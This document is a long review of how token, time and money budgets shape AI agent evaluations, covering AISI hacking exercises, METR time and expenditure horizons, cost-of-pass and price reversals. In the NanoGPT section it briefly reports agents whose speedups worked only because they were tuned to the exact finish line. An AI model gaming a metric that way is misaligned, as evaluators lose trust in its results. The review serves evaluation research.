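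In the five main benchmarks, a model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs the harness reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only confirmed that the answer was saved. The curve counts a run as a success from its first correct answer, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. The curve can therefore never fall, and in runs without feedback it counts successes that a user who doesn't know the right answer couldn't identify. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates dropped on most benchmarks, and they dropped most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

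These are the average gains from raising the usual budget to the one in the study:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
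| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

For the first two gains, the spread between models was nearly as large as the average gain. FrontierMath also had only 12 tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models were told when they were wrong and 8.3 points without that feedback, so part of the gain came from the feedback.

In AISI's summary of the same work, software tasks look much more sensitive to the budget. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. Both results can be right, because the table measures the gain from going beyond the most generous limit in common use. For Terminal-Bench, that limit is 3.3 hours, but the median task's limit is 15 minutes. Most tasks would therefore probably gain more than the table's 1.3 points.

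Extra tokens also stop helping if the harness doesn't let the model use them. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run early when a small model judged three or more answers in a row to be equivalent. Without feedback, over 90% of runs on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro ended this way, and fewer than 8% ran out of tokens. On Terminal-Bench, 34% ran out of tokens. When scores stop rising with a larger budget, the model may have been unable to make further progress, or the harness may have stopped the run too soon.

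Even whether a curve counts as flat can depend on chance. The researchers call a curve flat if it rises by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget. On FrontierMath, with 12 tasks run five times each, one late success raises the curve by 1.7 points, enough for it to count as still rising. The evidence is firmer for Terminal-Bench and AISI's hacking exercises, where every model's curve was still rising at the budget limit.

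### Where newer models improve

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that no earlier model could, because it succeeds more consistently, or because it finishes with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues distinguish these three causes. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs. Reliability is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many output tokens it needs to solve them.

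Their regressions give the following estimated changes from the oldest model to the newest, for a task of average difficulty:

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
| Hacking exercises | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
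| HealthBench | +10 points | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. That is a fair summary, but after one year models needed only a quarter of the tokens for a hacking exercise, which is also a big change. Token use still fell by 60% on the 27 exercises that every model could solve.

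An evaluation with a low budget misses many of the tasks that newer models have become able to solve, because those tasks tend to be hard and may need long runs. A low budget affects weaker models less. On Odysseys, for instance, doubling the step limit greatly helped Claude Opus 4.6 but did nothing for the small Qwen model on the hard tasks. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test.

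The same distinction helps explain why newer models often use more tokens overall. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (an essay by an AI safety group) separates using more compute on the same task from using more because the task is larger. Users can afford only so much of the first because they pay for it again on every task, whereas developers can spread the cost of training over all later use. According to the essay, most recent progress probably doesn't depend on unsustainable spending of the first kind. The falling token counts on shared tasks support that view, although Claude Sonnet 5 wrote more per task than Sonnet 4.6 on the same set of tests.

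### What is 250 rounds in tokens?

McFadyen and colleagues had to convert the usual budgets in the first table to tokens, because public leaderboards limit SWE-Bench Pro in rounds and Terminal-Bench in minutes. They used their own runs, which had neither limit, and counted the tokens each run had used by the point where the public limit would have stopped it. They then averaged these counts for each model and took the median across the models.

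On SWE-Bench Pro, 50 rounds took about 473,000 tokens and 250 rounds took about 16 million, so five times as many rounds took about 34 times as many tokens.

Input grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds, but even that doesn't quite account for the increase. If every round adds the same amount of text, the factor is at most

$$\frac{250 \times 249}{50 \times 49} \approx 25.$$

A long first prompt would make the factor smaller, and so would compaction, which the harness applied once the context passed 130,000 tokens. So something else must have raised the factor.

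The first 50 rounds averaged about 9,500 tokens each, and the next 200 about 78,000. For the context to grow that much, the agents must have added text at least one and a half times as fast after round 50 as before. They may have done so, for example by running bigger tests late in the job, or the two figures may describe different runs. Many runs presumably finished before round 250, and McFadyen and colleagues don't explain how they counted those. If they left them out, the higher figure describes only the longest runs, which may have involved more text from the start.

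The result for time is the opposite. On Terminal-Bench, a budget of 10 minutes corresponded to about 0.9 million tokens and one of 3.3 hours to 7.3 million, so 20 times as much time meant only eight times as many tokens. Agents sometimes wait for slow programs, and many may have finished long before 3.3 hours. The study's limit of 10 million tokens also lowered the higher figure.

Anyone who reuses these conversions has to assume that:

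- other agents add as much text per round as these six models did in this harness, and compact their history at a similar point;
- an agent spends its first 50 rounds the same way whether or not it has to stop there;
- the average run is typical, though a few very long runs can raise an average a lot;
- for time limits, the provider and the tools run at the same speed.

McFadyen and colleagues use the converted limits only to mark the usual budgets on their curves and to calculate the gains. That is a reasonable use for an estimate that could easily be off by a factor of two. It would be risky to assume that 16 million tokens is equivalent to 250 rounds for a different model.

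### The budget moves the time horizon

AISI estimates time horizons for its hacking exercises at a success rate of 80%. The horizon of the best models was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

Agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, so a token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. At the rate of AISI's simulated network attack, about 1.5 million tokens per human hour, 2.5 million tokens would cover tasks of up to 1 hour and 40 minutes, and 50 million would cover tasks of up to 33 hours. By this estimate, the best models' horizon was close to the longest task the small budget allowed, but less than half the longest task the large budget allowed. Something other than tokens was therefore probably limiting the models when they had the large budget.

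A small budget also flattens the trend in the length of tasks that models can do. If an old model can do one-hour tasks and a new one can do 14-hour tasks, the small budget hardly affects the old model but limits the new one to tasks of about two hours. The new model then seems to handle tasks twice as long as the old one, instead of 14 times as long. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

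Using the small budget, AISI had previously estimated that horizons on these exercises doubled every 4.7 months. A 60% steeper trend would shorten that to about 2.9 months, though the two estimates cover different periods. For comparison, when METR changed its tasks and software in January 2026, its trend since 2023 became about 26% steeper.

A tight limit can also be useful when tasks are too easy for the best models, because it spreads their scores out. METR gives this as a reason to fix the budget in its July 2026 note on ways to measure ability, and quotes a post in which AISI says that success rates without the 2.5-million-token limit are too high to calculate a horizon. That makes the 14-hour figure rather rough. A tight limit can still show which model does more with the same tokens, but evaluators shouldn't present the result as the most a model can do.

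This problem may affect METR's own horizons less. Its original study set token limits high enough for success rates to level off, and METR still checks after each set of runs whether the model had enough tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) also notes that, according to METR's results, very large budgets may not keep improving performance on some software tasks. So the sevenfold change on hacking exercises is a poor guide to how much METR's numbers would move.

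### One long run or ten short ones?

An evaluator with 10 million tokens can use them for one run or for ten runs of 1 million each. If each short run had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of the ten would succeed 89% of the time. But if the task takes 3 million tokens, all ten short runs will fail and the long one may succeed.

McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by splitting the same total budget into ten parts and counting a task as solved if any part led to a correct answer. At the full budget, ten runs did better on average on all five benchmarks:

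| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

In the first two benchmarks, the model had no tools and could answer straight away, so even a short run was long enough. In the others, it first had to explore files or run code. Newer models gained less from splitting one long run into several short ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

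The comparison favours the short runs in two ways. First, it leaves out the work of recognising the correct answer among the ten, which is easy if the software comes with good tests and hard if the question needs an expert. Second, only the total token limits were equal. Almost all the long runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended before reaching their limit, usually because the model kept repeating its answer, so the ten short runs may have used many more tokens than the single long run.

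### Does the agent know its budget?

Agents can adapt their plans to a budget, at least when an evaluator tells them the limit. Huang and colleagues found that some models could fit ten steps into three rounds if the instructions included a three-round limit.

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on agents that search the web. They set the budget in tool calls because the number of calls determines how much outside information an agent can get, and because a suitable token budget is hard to choose in advance. Their Budget Tracker adds a short message after each tool result with the number of searches and page visits the agent has used and has left.

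These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp:

| | Limit per tool | Searches made | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 7.9 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| No tracker | 30 | 13.8 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| No tracker | 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| Tracker | 10 | 8.5 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

Without the tracker, the agent made about 14 searches whether the limit was 30 or 100. It stopped because it concluded that it had an answer or was stuck, so raising the limit couldn't show what it would do with more effort. With the tracker, the agent was as accurate at a limit of 10 as it was at a limit of 100 without it, and it cost 31% less.

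That last comparison is less reliable than it looks. Accuracy without the tracker rose by two points between the limits of 30 and 100, though the agent hardly searched more, so some of that rise is probably chance. The stronger evidence is that the tracker raised accuracy for all three models on all three search benchmarks, by between 1.0 and 2.6 points. But the tracker also gives advice on how to spend the budget, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the information from that of the advice. The models are also from 2025, and newer ones may be better at pacing their work.

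On a success curve, the score for 2 million tokens can differ depending on whether it was read off a run that could use 30 million or came from an agent that was told it had 2 million. METR notes that the two methods give the same score only if the agent's behaviour at each point depends on what has already happened and not on what it expects. METR recommends telling both agents and humans their budget and how they will be scored, but says it is unclear how much difference this makes in practice.

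### What evaluations leave out

A reader can allow for the budget only if the evaluator reports it. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources with results for the seven benchmarks, including papers, developers' announcements and leaderboards:

| Detail | Sources that don't state it |
|---|---|
| Limit on rounds | 93% |
| Limit on cost | 93% |
| Limit on time | 77% |
| Limit on tokens | 69% |
| Number of runs per task | 56% |
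| Number of answers allowed per run | 46% |

Evaluators don't need all four limits, so the rows need not all reach zero. An evaluation may limit time instead of rounds, for example. But when a source doesn't report a limit, readers can't tell whether there was one.

Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on FrontierMath, raised its main token budget for the benchmark from 100,000 to 1 million during 2025. Someone who compared scores from before and after without knowing this would confuse the effect of the tenfold larger budget with improvement in the models. SWE-Bench Pro's original paper, which is unusually clear about its limits, allowed 50 rounds and $2 per run, while a later leaderboard allowed up to 250 rounds.

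### What better practice costs

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting success over a range of budgets, stating the rules on answers and feedback, and comparing models at equal budgets over the same wide range. Results at the high end of the range show what a well-funded group could get from a model, and results at the low end show what almost anyone could get.

In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each equal gain took more additional tokens than the last. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per run.

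Individual runs were affordable. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI and allowed 1,000 rounds, paid under $1 per run for easy tasks and close to $100 for a few hard ones. The expense comes from the number of tasks and repeats. At $10 a run, running each of AISI's 71 exercises five times costs $3,550 per model.

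AISI also describes choosing a limit by the cost per success. That cost is high when the limit is too low for runs to succeed, falls as successes appear, and rises again once raising the limit mostly prolongs runs that fail. The limit with the lowest cost per success suits someone who wants solutions cheaply, but the agent's performance at that limit can be well below its best. If 100 runs with a low limit cost $100 and produce 20 successes, each success costs $5. If a higher limit produces 30 successes for $240, each costs $8. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities would still need the result from the higher limit, particularly since about 8% of AISI's tasks had their first success only between 10 and 50 million tokens.

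Evaluators can also save tokens by making fewer runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that stops repeating a test once the estimated score is precise enough or has stopped changing. It requires more data if the model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because one rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for. In trials, it cut 57–97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. But these trials used ordinary question and writing tests, where runs are short and cheap to repeat. An evaluator who planned only five long runs per task would have far fewer to cut. The tool also doesn't shorten individual runs, and some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

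Forecasting from short runs would save more compute. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (2026), Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues looked at individual tasks instead of the average. They found that an agent's successful runs on one task tend to take similar numbers of tokens on a logarithmic scale. The success rate on that task therefore climbs over a fairly narrow range of budgets, and the average rises smoothly because different tasks have different ranges. They used this pattern to distinguish successive generations of models with 20 runs limited to 1 million tokens, compared with 535 runs of up to 50 million tokens each in the full evaluation. But the method can't reliably predict which new tasks a new model can solve, so they expect evaluators to keep needing longer runs.

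In 2026, evaluators adopted some of these recommendations. AISI now tests the best models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports reach and reliability at each. It is also trying to define a minimum informative budget, the point beyond which more tokens no longer bring new tasks within reach. Artificial Analysis publishes token counts and costs for each effort setting. In July, METR advised reporting a single score only if extra spending barely changes it, and otherwise using a measure that accounts for the gains from extra spending.

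## Would money, computation or human time be a better common unit?

Money is probably the best unit for comparing what different agents, or an agent and a person, spend on the same task. Human time is better for describing how big the task is. Computation avoids some of the problems with money, but people outside the AI companies can rarely measure it.

None of the counts covered so far provides a common unit for all of these comparisons. People don't use tokens, one model's tokens differ from another's, and an agent that rents machines to run experiments may spend most of its budget on the machines rather than on tokens.

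### The cost of a correct answer

A cheap agent that usually fails can be expensive to use. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, therefore measure the expected amount of money it takes to get one correct answer. If an attempt costs $C$ on average and succeeds with probability $R$, the cost-of-pass is

$$v = \frac{C}{R}.$$

An agent that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time has a cost-of-pass of $4. One that costs $1 and succeeds 20% of the time has a cost-of-pass of $5, so each success costs more on average.

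The formula works because independent attempts with success probability $R$ take $1/R$ tries on average to succeed. Assuming independence is reasonable when an agent starts afresh on the same problem each time, but the formula gives the wrong answer if $R$ is an average over different problems. Suppose an agent costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 10% on another. The average success rate of 50% suggests $2 per success, but calculated separately, the tasks cost $1.11 and $10 per success, or $5.56 on average.

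If a model never solves a problem, its cost-of-pass for that problem is infinite. Erol and colleagues therefore add a human expert to the list of options and take the cheapest option for each problem. This keeps the average finite and puts people and models on the same scale.

The formula also leaves out the cost of checking whether an answer is correct. If a person reviews every attempt for $10, the two agents above cost $24 and $55 per success, and the small difference between them becomes a large one. Erol and colleagues omit this cost from their main results but explain how to add it.

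They also show how badly the measure can fail when it leaves out the cost of checking answers. They told a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to answer at random on GPQA-Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test. This cost about $0.0002 per question, compared with $8.07 for the best real model with human experts as a fallback. Guessing is cheap only if checking the answers is free. With four options and a $10 check per guess, the guesser would cost $40 per correct answer, while a model that is right 80% of the time would cost $12.50 plus its own fees.

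*AI Agents That Matter*, a paper by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues that first appeared in 2024, called for controlling for cost before this formula existed. In a passage that METR quotes, the paper warns that pursuing accuracy alone can lead to unlimited spending. Its example is AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from nearly zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Some leaderboards now report cost as well as accuracy. Artificial Analysis lists a cost per task for each model and effort setting, and ARC Prize publishes the cost of its runs.

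### When the cheaper model costs more

Price per token, which many people use to compare models, can be a misleading guide to what a model costs to run. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on nine sets of questions and totalled the costs. They defined a model's listed price as its input price plus its output price, per million tokens. In 55 of 252 comparisons, or 21.8%, the model with the lower listed price cost more to run.

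| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed price | $3.50 | $15.75 |
| Output price per million tokens | $3 | $14 |
| Reasoning tokens | 208.7 million | 34.1 million |
| Cost of the reasoning tokens | $626 | $477 |
| Total cost | $643 | $527 |

Gemini's output tokens cost less than a quarter as much as GPT-5.2's, but it wrote six times as many reasoning tokens. On one contest problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini used 11,749. When Chen and colleagues recalculated all the bills without reasoning tokens, the average number of reversals per set of questions fell from 6.1 to 1.8.

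The largest reversal was on a general knowledge test, where Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 despite its lower listed price. Haiku apparently wasn't reasoning at length, so the gap partly reflects two different ways of working. Among models that all reasoned at length, Chen and colleagues give an example in which the model with the lower listed price cost 6.2 times as much as the other.

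Their May 2026 revision covers 12 sets of tasks, including some for agents, and finds reversals in 32% of comparisons. One model could take ten times as many turns as another on the same query, so Chen and colleagues now attribute the reversals to the number of turns as well as the reasoning. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* reports a similar pattern. Models whose weights anyone can download used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed models, so they sometimes cost more per query even though their tokens were cheaper.

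These results count against price lists, though they are often taken as a problem with money as a unit. The bill for the whole task already includes the extra tokens. One bill isn't enough, though, because the number of reasoning tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7 when the same model answered the same query again. Chen and colleagues also compare the cost of running the tests rather than the cost per correct answer, so some of the more expensive models may have been worth the extra money.

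### Prices change when effort doesn't

A more serious objection to using money is that the same run can cost a different amount next month. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the price premium for reasoning models fell from 83× to 0.51× within two quarters, after the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 brought competition. A fall like that reflects changes in the market far more than changes in how much work a task takes.

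Prices could also rise. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) argues that AI companies are attracting users with low prices that won't last, and quotes the head of the AI company Writer, who expects increases once the large developers go public. If some companies sell below cost and others don't, a comparison in dollars partly measures how much their investors are subsidizing prices. Large customers may also get undisclosed discounts.

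Some of the decline in cost is real progress, however. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models at about 27% accuracy on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The number of tokens fell by a factor of almost nine, but each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

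Human time also has a price, which depends on where the person lives. Erol and colleagues repeated their analysis with wages from India. On AIME, a mathematics contest, the expected cost of using o3-mini with a human fallback dropped from $2.03 to $0.49 per problem, although o3-mini did exactly the same work. The ranking of the models changed only a little, mostly in favour of small, cheap ones, because a failure costs less when the person who steps in is paid less.

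### Comparing whole curves

A cost-of-pass gives one number for a task that an agent either passes or fails. On many tasks, however, results vary in quality, and more spending often improves them. In its July 2026 note on ways to measure ability, METR therefore starts with two curves, which show the agent's score $s_A(x)$ and the human's score $s_H(x)$ after spending $x$. The spending can be in tokens or hours, but METR considers money the more natural choice for putting both curves on one graph.

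Suppose a person gains one point for every $20, and an agent's score is the square root of the dollars it spends. The agent starts fast and slows down, while the person keeps going at the same rate. METR's measures then come out as follows:

| Measure | What it compares | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | Scores after $100 | Agent 10, human 5 |
| Spending at fixed score | Cost of reaching 10 points | Agent $100, human $200 |
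| Expenditure horizon | The largest budget at which the agent still matches the human | $400 |
| Expenditure saving | The most one can save by using the agent | $100 |

The first measure is how most evaluations work, and the second is useful for tracking falling costs. In symbols, the expenditure horizon is

$$\sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}.$$

This horizon doesn't show when to switch from the agent to a person. In the example, the agent is ahead of the person up to $400, but someone who can use both should switch to the person after $100. Each further dollar then buys more from the person, provided the agent's work hasn't made the person's job harder. METR says the saving reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

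The buyer can't get another 10 points by running the agent again for another $100. According to METR, this may be because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, and a second run mostly finds the same ones.

Either curve may change shape over time. If an agent beats people at every budget, the curves never cross and the horizon has no finite value, but one can still compare the cost of reaching a given score.

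### The expenditure horizon on NanoGPT

METR (2026) tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time in 82 steps from about 45 minutes to under two.

To price the human work, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who estimated that six of their records took about 140 hours and produced a total speedup of 9.8%. A language model also estimated the effort from the code and discussion behind each record. Its estimates were too low compared with the interviews, so METR corrected them upward and arrived at about 16 hours for each 1% improvement. At $150 per hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

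METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000 to spend on tokens and processors, and let them work for up to five days, starting from a record set in March 2026. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR measured the training times again. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speedup, about 1.5%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with about 1%.

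The horizon depends heavily on what one assumes about people:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR expected the models' relative positions to stay the same if its assumption about the cost of human work changed. They do if human work is more expensive than METR thinks. But if it is 2.5 times cheaper, Opus's horizon shrinks by a factor of 27 and GPT-5.5 moves ahead. The curves then cross after a speedup of little more than 0.1%, before either agent has found its larger improvements. At the other extreme, $14,400 is more than METR budgeted for a run, so that figure is presumably based on the assumption that Opus would have found no further improvements.

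The human and agent figures also don't include the same costs. Experiments made up 70–90% of the agents' spending in most runs, while METR left processor costs out of the human figure. Those costs were small compared with the value of the contributors' time. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on processors for 25 records between them, or roughly $280 per record, while the 24 hours they spent on each record were worth about $3,600. The agents were much more wasteful with experiments, which METR attributes to having given them constant access to 32 processors. METR doesn't expect cheaper experiments to change the horizons much, because the agents' curves had flattened out.

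Quality is harder to price. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the remaining changes worked only because the agents had tuned them to the exact finish line. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR didn't test the newest models of the time, and several more generations have come out since July. The low horizons are therefore more a demonstration of the method than a guide to what agents can do now.

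### Are agents getting more expensive per hour?

Time horizons measure the tasks an agent can do by how long they take people, but leave out what the agent costs. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) combines the two by defining an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. If an agent's 50% horizon is two hours and it spends $20 on a task that takes people that long, its hourly cost is $10, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

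Ord read the costs off a METR chart of how each model's horizon grows with spending. At their cheapest, models ranged from 40 cents per hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Near the limits of their abilities, they cost far more. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 per hour.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, which could at first make the best agents too expensive to use on the longest tasks they can do. He noted that the chart covers few models and that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from the prices of o1, an expensive older model.

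Redwood Research drew the distinction between larger tasks and more computing on the same task in a reply to Ord. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote it, argued that what matters is whether agents' costs are rising as a share of human costs. In the discussion that followed, he added that METR's chart shows what happens when agents are cut off early, and that an agent that knew it had only $2 might work differently and get more done. Ord agreed that the curves don't show the best performance available at each price.

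A later analysis on Redwood Research's blog uses the cost of individual runs, whereas Ord used the maximum an agent was allowed to spend on any task. The difference is large because most tasks don't use the maximum. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but on METR's chart it reaches a horizon of that length only when allowed more than $10 per task. The larger allowance pays for a few successes on tasks of four hours or more, which raise the horizon because it comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks. Ord's method then counts the cost of those successes as the cost of a much shorter task.

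For the models current at the time, a successful run on a task near the model's 50% horizon cost about 3% as much as a person, with no upward trend. Even if failed runs cost just as much, the cost-of-pass would be only about 6% of the human cost. Capping spending at one thirty-second of the human cost hardly slowed the growth in horizons, which still doubled about every three months.

This is better evidence than the chart, though the successful runs may have been on cheaper tasks, and the costs are estimated from total token counts, assuming an equal split between input and output. But the estimates would have to be too low by a factor of more than ten for agents to cost nearly as much as humans. Ord's worry could still come true for later models or for work where agents keep improving as they spend more. Even then, if costs keep falling as fast as Epoch AI estimates, tasks that are too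 expensive for agents at first will soon become affordable.

### Pricing people and agents together

In May 2026, some forecasters proposed a way around the shortage of people willing to do long tasks without AI: let people use agents however they like, and measure the task by the combined cost of both. If $h$ is the number of human hours, $w$ the hourly wage and $a$ the spending on AI, the size of the task is

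$$wh + a.$$

Converting human time to money also works for jobs that several people share, and it partly accounts for differences in skill. An expert who takes two hours at $300 an hour and a beginner who takes ten hours at $60 an hour both cost $600, although the beginner takes five times as long.

The drawback is that the answer goes out of date even faster than an ordinary price. Suppose that in 2026 a task takes ten hours of an engineer's time at $150 an hour and $50 of AI use, for a total of $1,550. A year later, a better agent does most of the same task for $100 and the engineer spends two hours checking it, for a total of $400. Adjusting the old figure for cheaper tokens would barely help, because most of the saving comes from the agent doing work the engineer used to do.

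The proposed remedy is to keep dated baskets of tasks, with one priced in the second quarter of 2026, for example, and another in the first quarter of 2027. Comparisons within a basket are then fair. The obvious way to compare baskets is to price some of the same tasks in both, as statisticians do with consumer prices, but that means paying people to do old tasks again. Combined cost also seems unlikely to replace human time for long, because it depends more on which agents are available at the time as agents do more of the work.

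### Computation, energy and clock time

Computation doesn't depend on prices, discounts or how a model splits text into tokens. An outsider can estimate it for a model whose size is public, using the rule of thumb that each token takes two operations per active parameter. Qwen3.5 uses 17 billion parameters per token, so it would need about 1.5 quadrillion operations to process all 43,500 distinct tokens in the invented 20-round bug fix once. Without caching, it would process 490,000 tokens and need about 17 quadrillion operations, so computation still depends partly on how the provider runs the model.

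Outsiders can't do this calculation for the leading closed models, because the developers don't publish the models' size and may run extra attempts that never appear in the log. Computation also can't be used to compare agents with people, because people don't work in countable operations.

Measuring energy would show how much electricity a run uses, and the figure would be lower on more efficient chips. But a provider's machines handle many users' requests together, so only the provider can work out one run's share of the electricity. That share also changes when the provider buys new machines, even if the agent does the same thing. Energy therefore suits questions about power use but is a poor measure of the size of a task.

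Anyone can measure clock time, and it applies to both people and agents. It is the right unit for someone waiting for an answer. The problem with using it to measure effort is that people can often pay to reduce it. For example, Anthropic's fast mode can write the same text in 40% of the time for twice the price, so the measured effort falls by more than half in clock time but doubles in money.

Working in parallel separates time and cost even further. If five copies of a model answer a question at once and vote, they take about as long as one copy but cost five times as much. Erol and colleagues found that voting was rarely worth the money in their tests, but note that it could look very good if the aim were to save time. METR saw a similar effect on NanoGPT, where agents that could run experiments in parallel spent their token budget about twice as fast.

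### Why human time is hard to replace

Unlike the other units, human time doesn't change when a new model comes out or a provider cuts its prices, so it can be used to compare models released years apart. A task that took engineers four hours in 2025 is still a four-hour task for engineers who work in the same way. METR also argues that if an agent's horizon were stable across tasks, one could predict its performance on a new task from how long the task takes people, without testing the agent.

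The horizon isn't that stable, as GPT-5's results on tasks of about two hours showed. *How to game the METR plot* adds that METR's original data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the best models of 2025. Each task counted for seven percentage points of the success rate in that range, and the topics were public, so a developer could have raised its model's horizon by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. METR has since added many longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates.

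A deeper objection is that time may be the wrong scale. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* gives the discovery of the laws of electromagnetism as an example of a task whose difficulty may not be measurable in the same units as that of others. We can count the years it took, but a thousand engineers with a day each wouldn't have made the discovery, and one average engineer with a thousand days probably wouldn't have either. This objection is convincing for research of that kind but much weaker for fixing software, where most competent people eventually succeed and the question is how long they need.

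Money has the same problem, because the human side of a cost estimate is usually time multiplied by a wage. The wage adds a further assumption. METR valued an hour of work on NanoGPT at $150, while the engineers in Ord's chart cost $120 an hour, so the same hour of work is valued 25% higher in one estimate than in the other. If an evaluator publishes the hours and the wage separately, readers can apply their own wage, but they can't recover the hours from the total alone.

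## Can the effort a task will take be predicted before it is run?

Rounds, tool calls and tokens can be counted only after an agent has run, but a budget has to be set before the run starts. Counts from failed runs also can't show how hard a task is if no agent has solved it. Forecasts made in advance are so far rough, though they improve a lot once the run is under way or after one trial run. Predictions of difficulty are about as rough as predictions of tokens, and get worse for unfamiliar kinds of task.

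### Asking the agent for an estimate

An obvious way to forecast a task's effort is to ask the agent that will do the work. Bai and colleagues tried this with the eight models and 500 coding tasks from their main study. Each agent could look through the project's code and run commands, but had to finish by estimating how many tokens it would need for the task instead of producing a fix. The instructions told it to divide the job into stages and included one worked example. Each model made three estimates per task.

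The highest correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so even the best estimates explained only about 15% of the variation. Input tokens were harder to predict than output tokens for every model except Kimi-K2, which reached 0.38 on input. This is probably because a wrong guess about the number of rounds affects the input total much more than the output total.

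All eight models underestimated how many tokens they would use, especially input tokens. Multiplying every estimate by the same number could correct for this, but it wouldn't strengthen the weak correlation between estimated and actual use.

Making the estimates also uses tokens. GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many tokens on its estimate as on the task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 32% as many. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the estimate as on the task.

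Agents are also too confident in their estimates. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked agents for ranges that should contain the actual total 90% of the time. The agents' ranges contained it only 53% of the time. The researchers' own forecasting method reached 82%, but its ranges were more than twice as wide.

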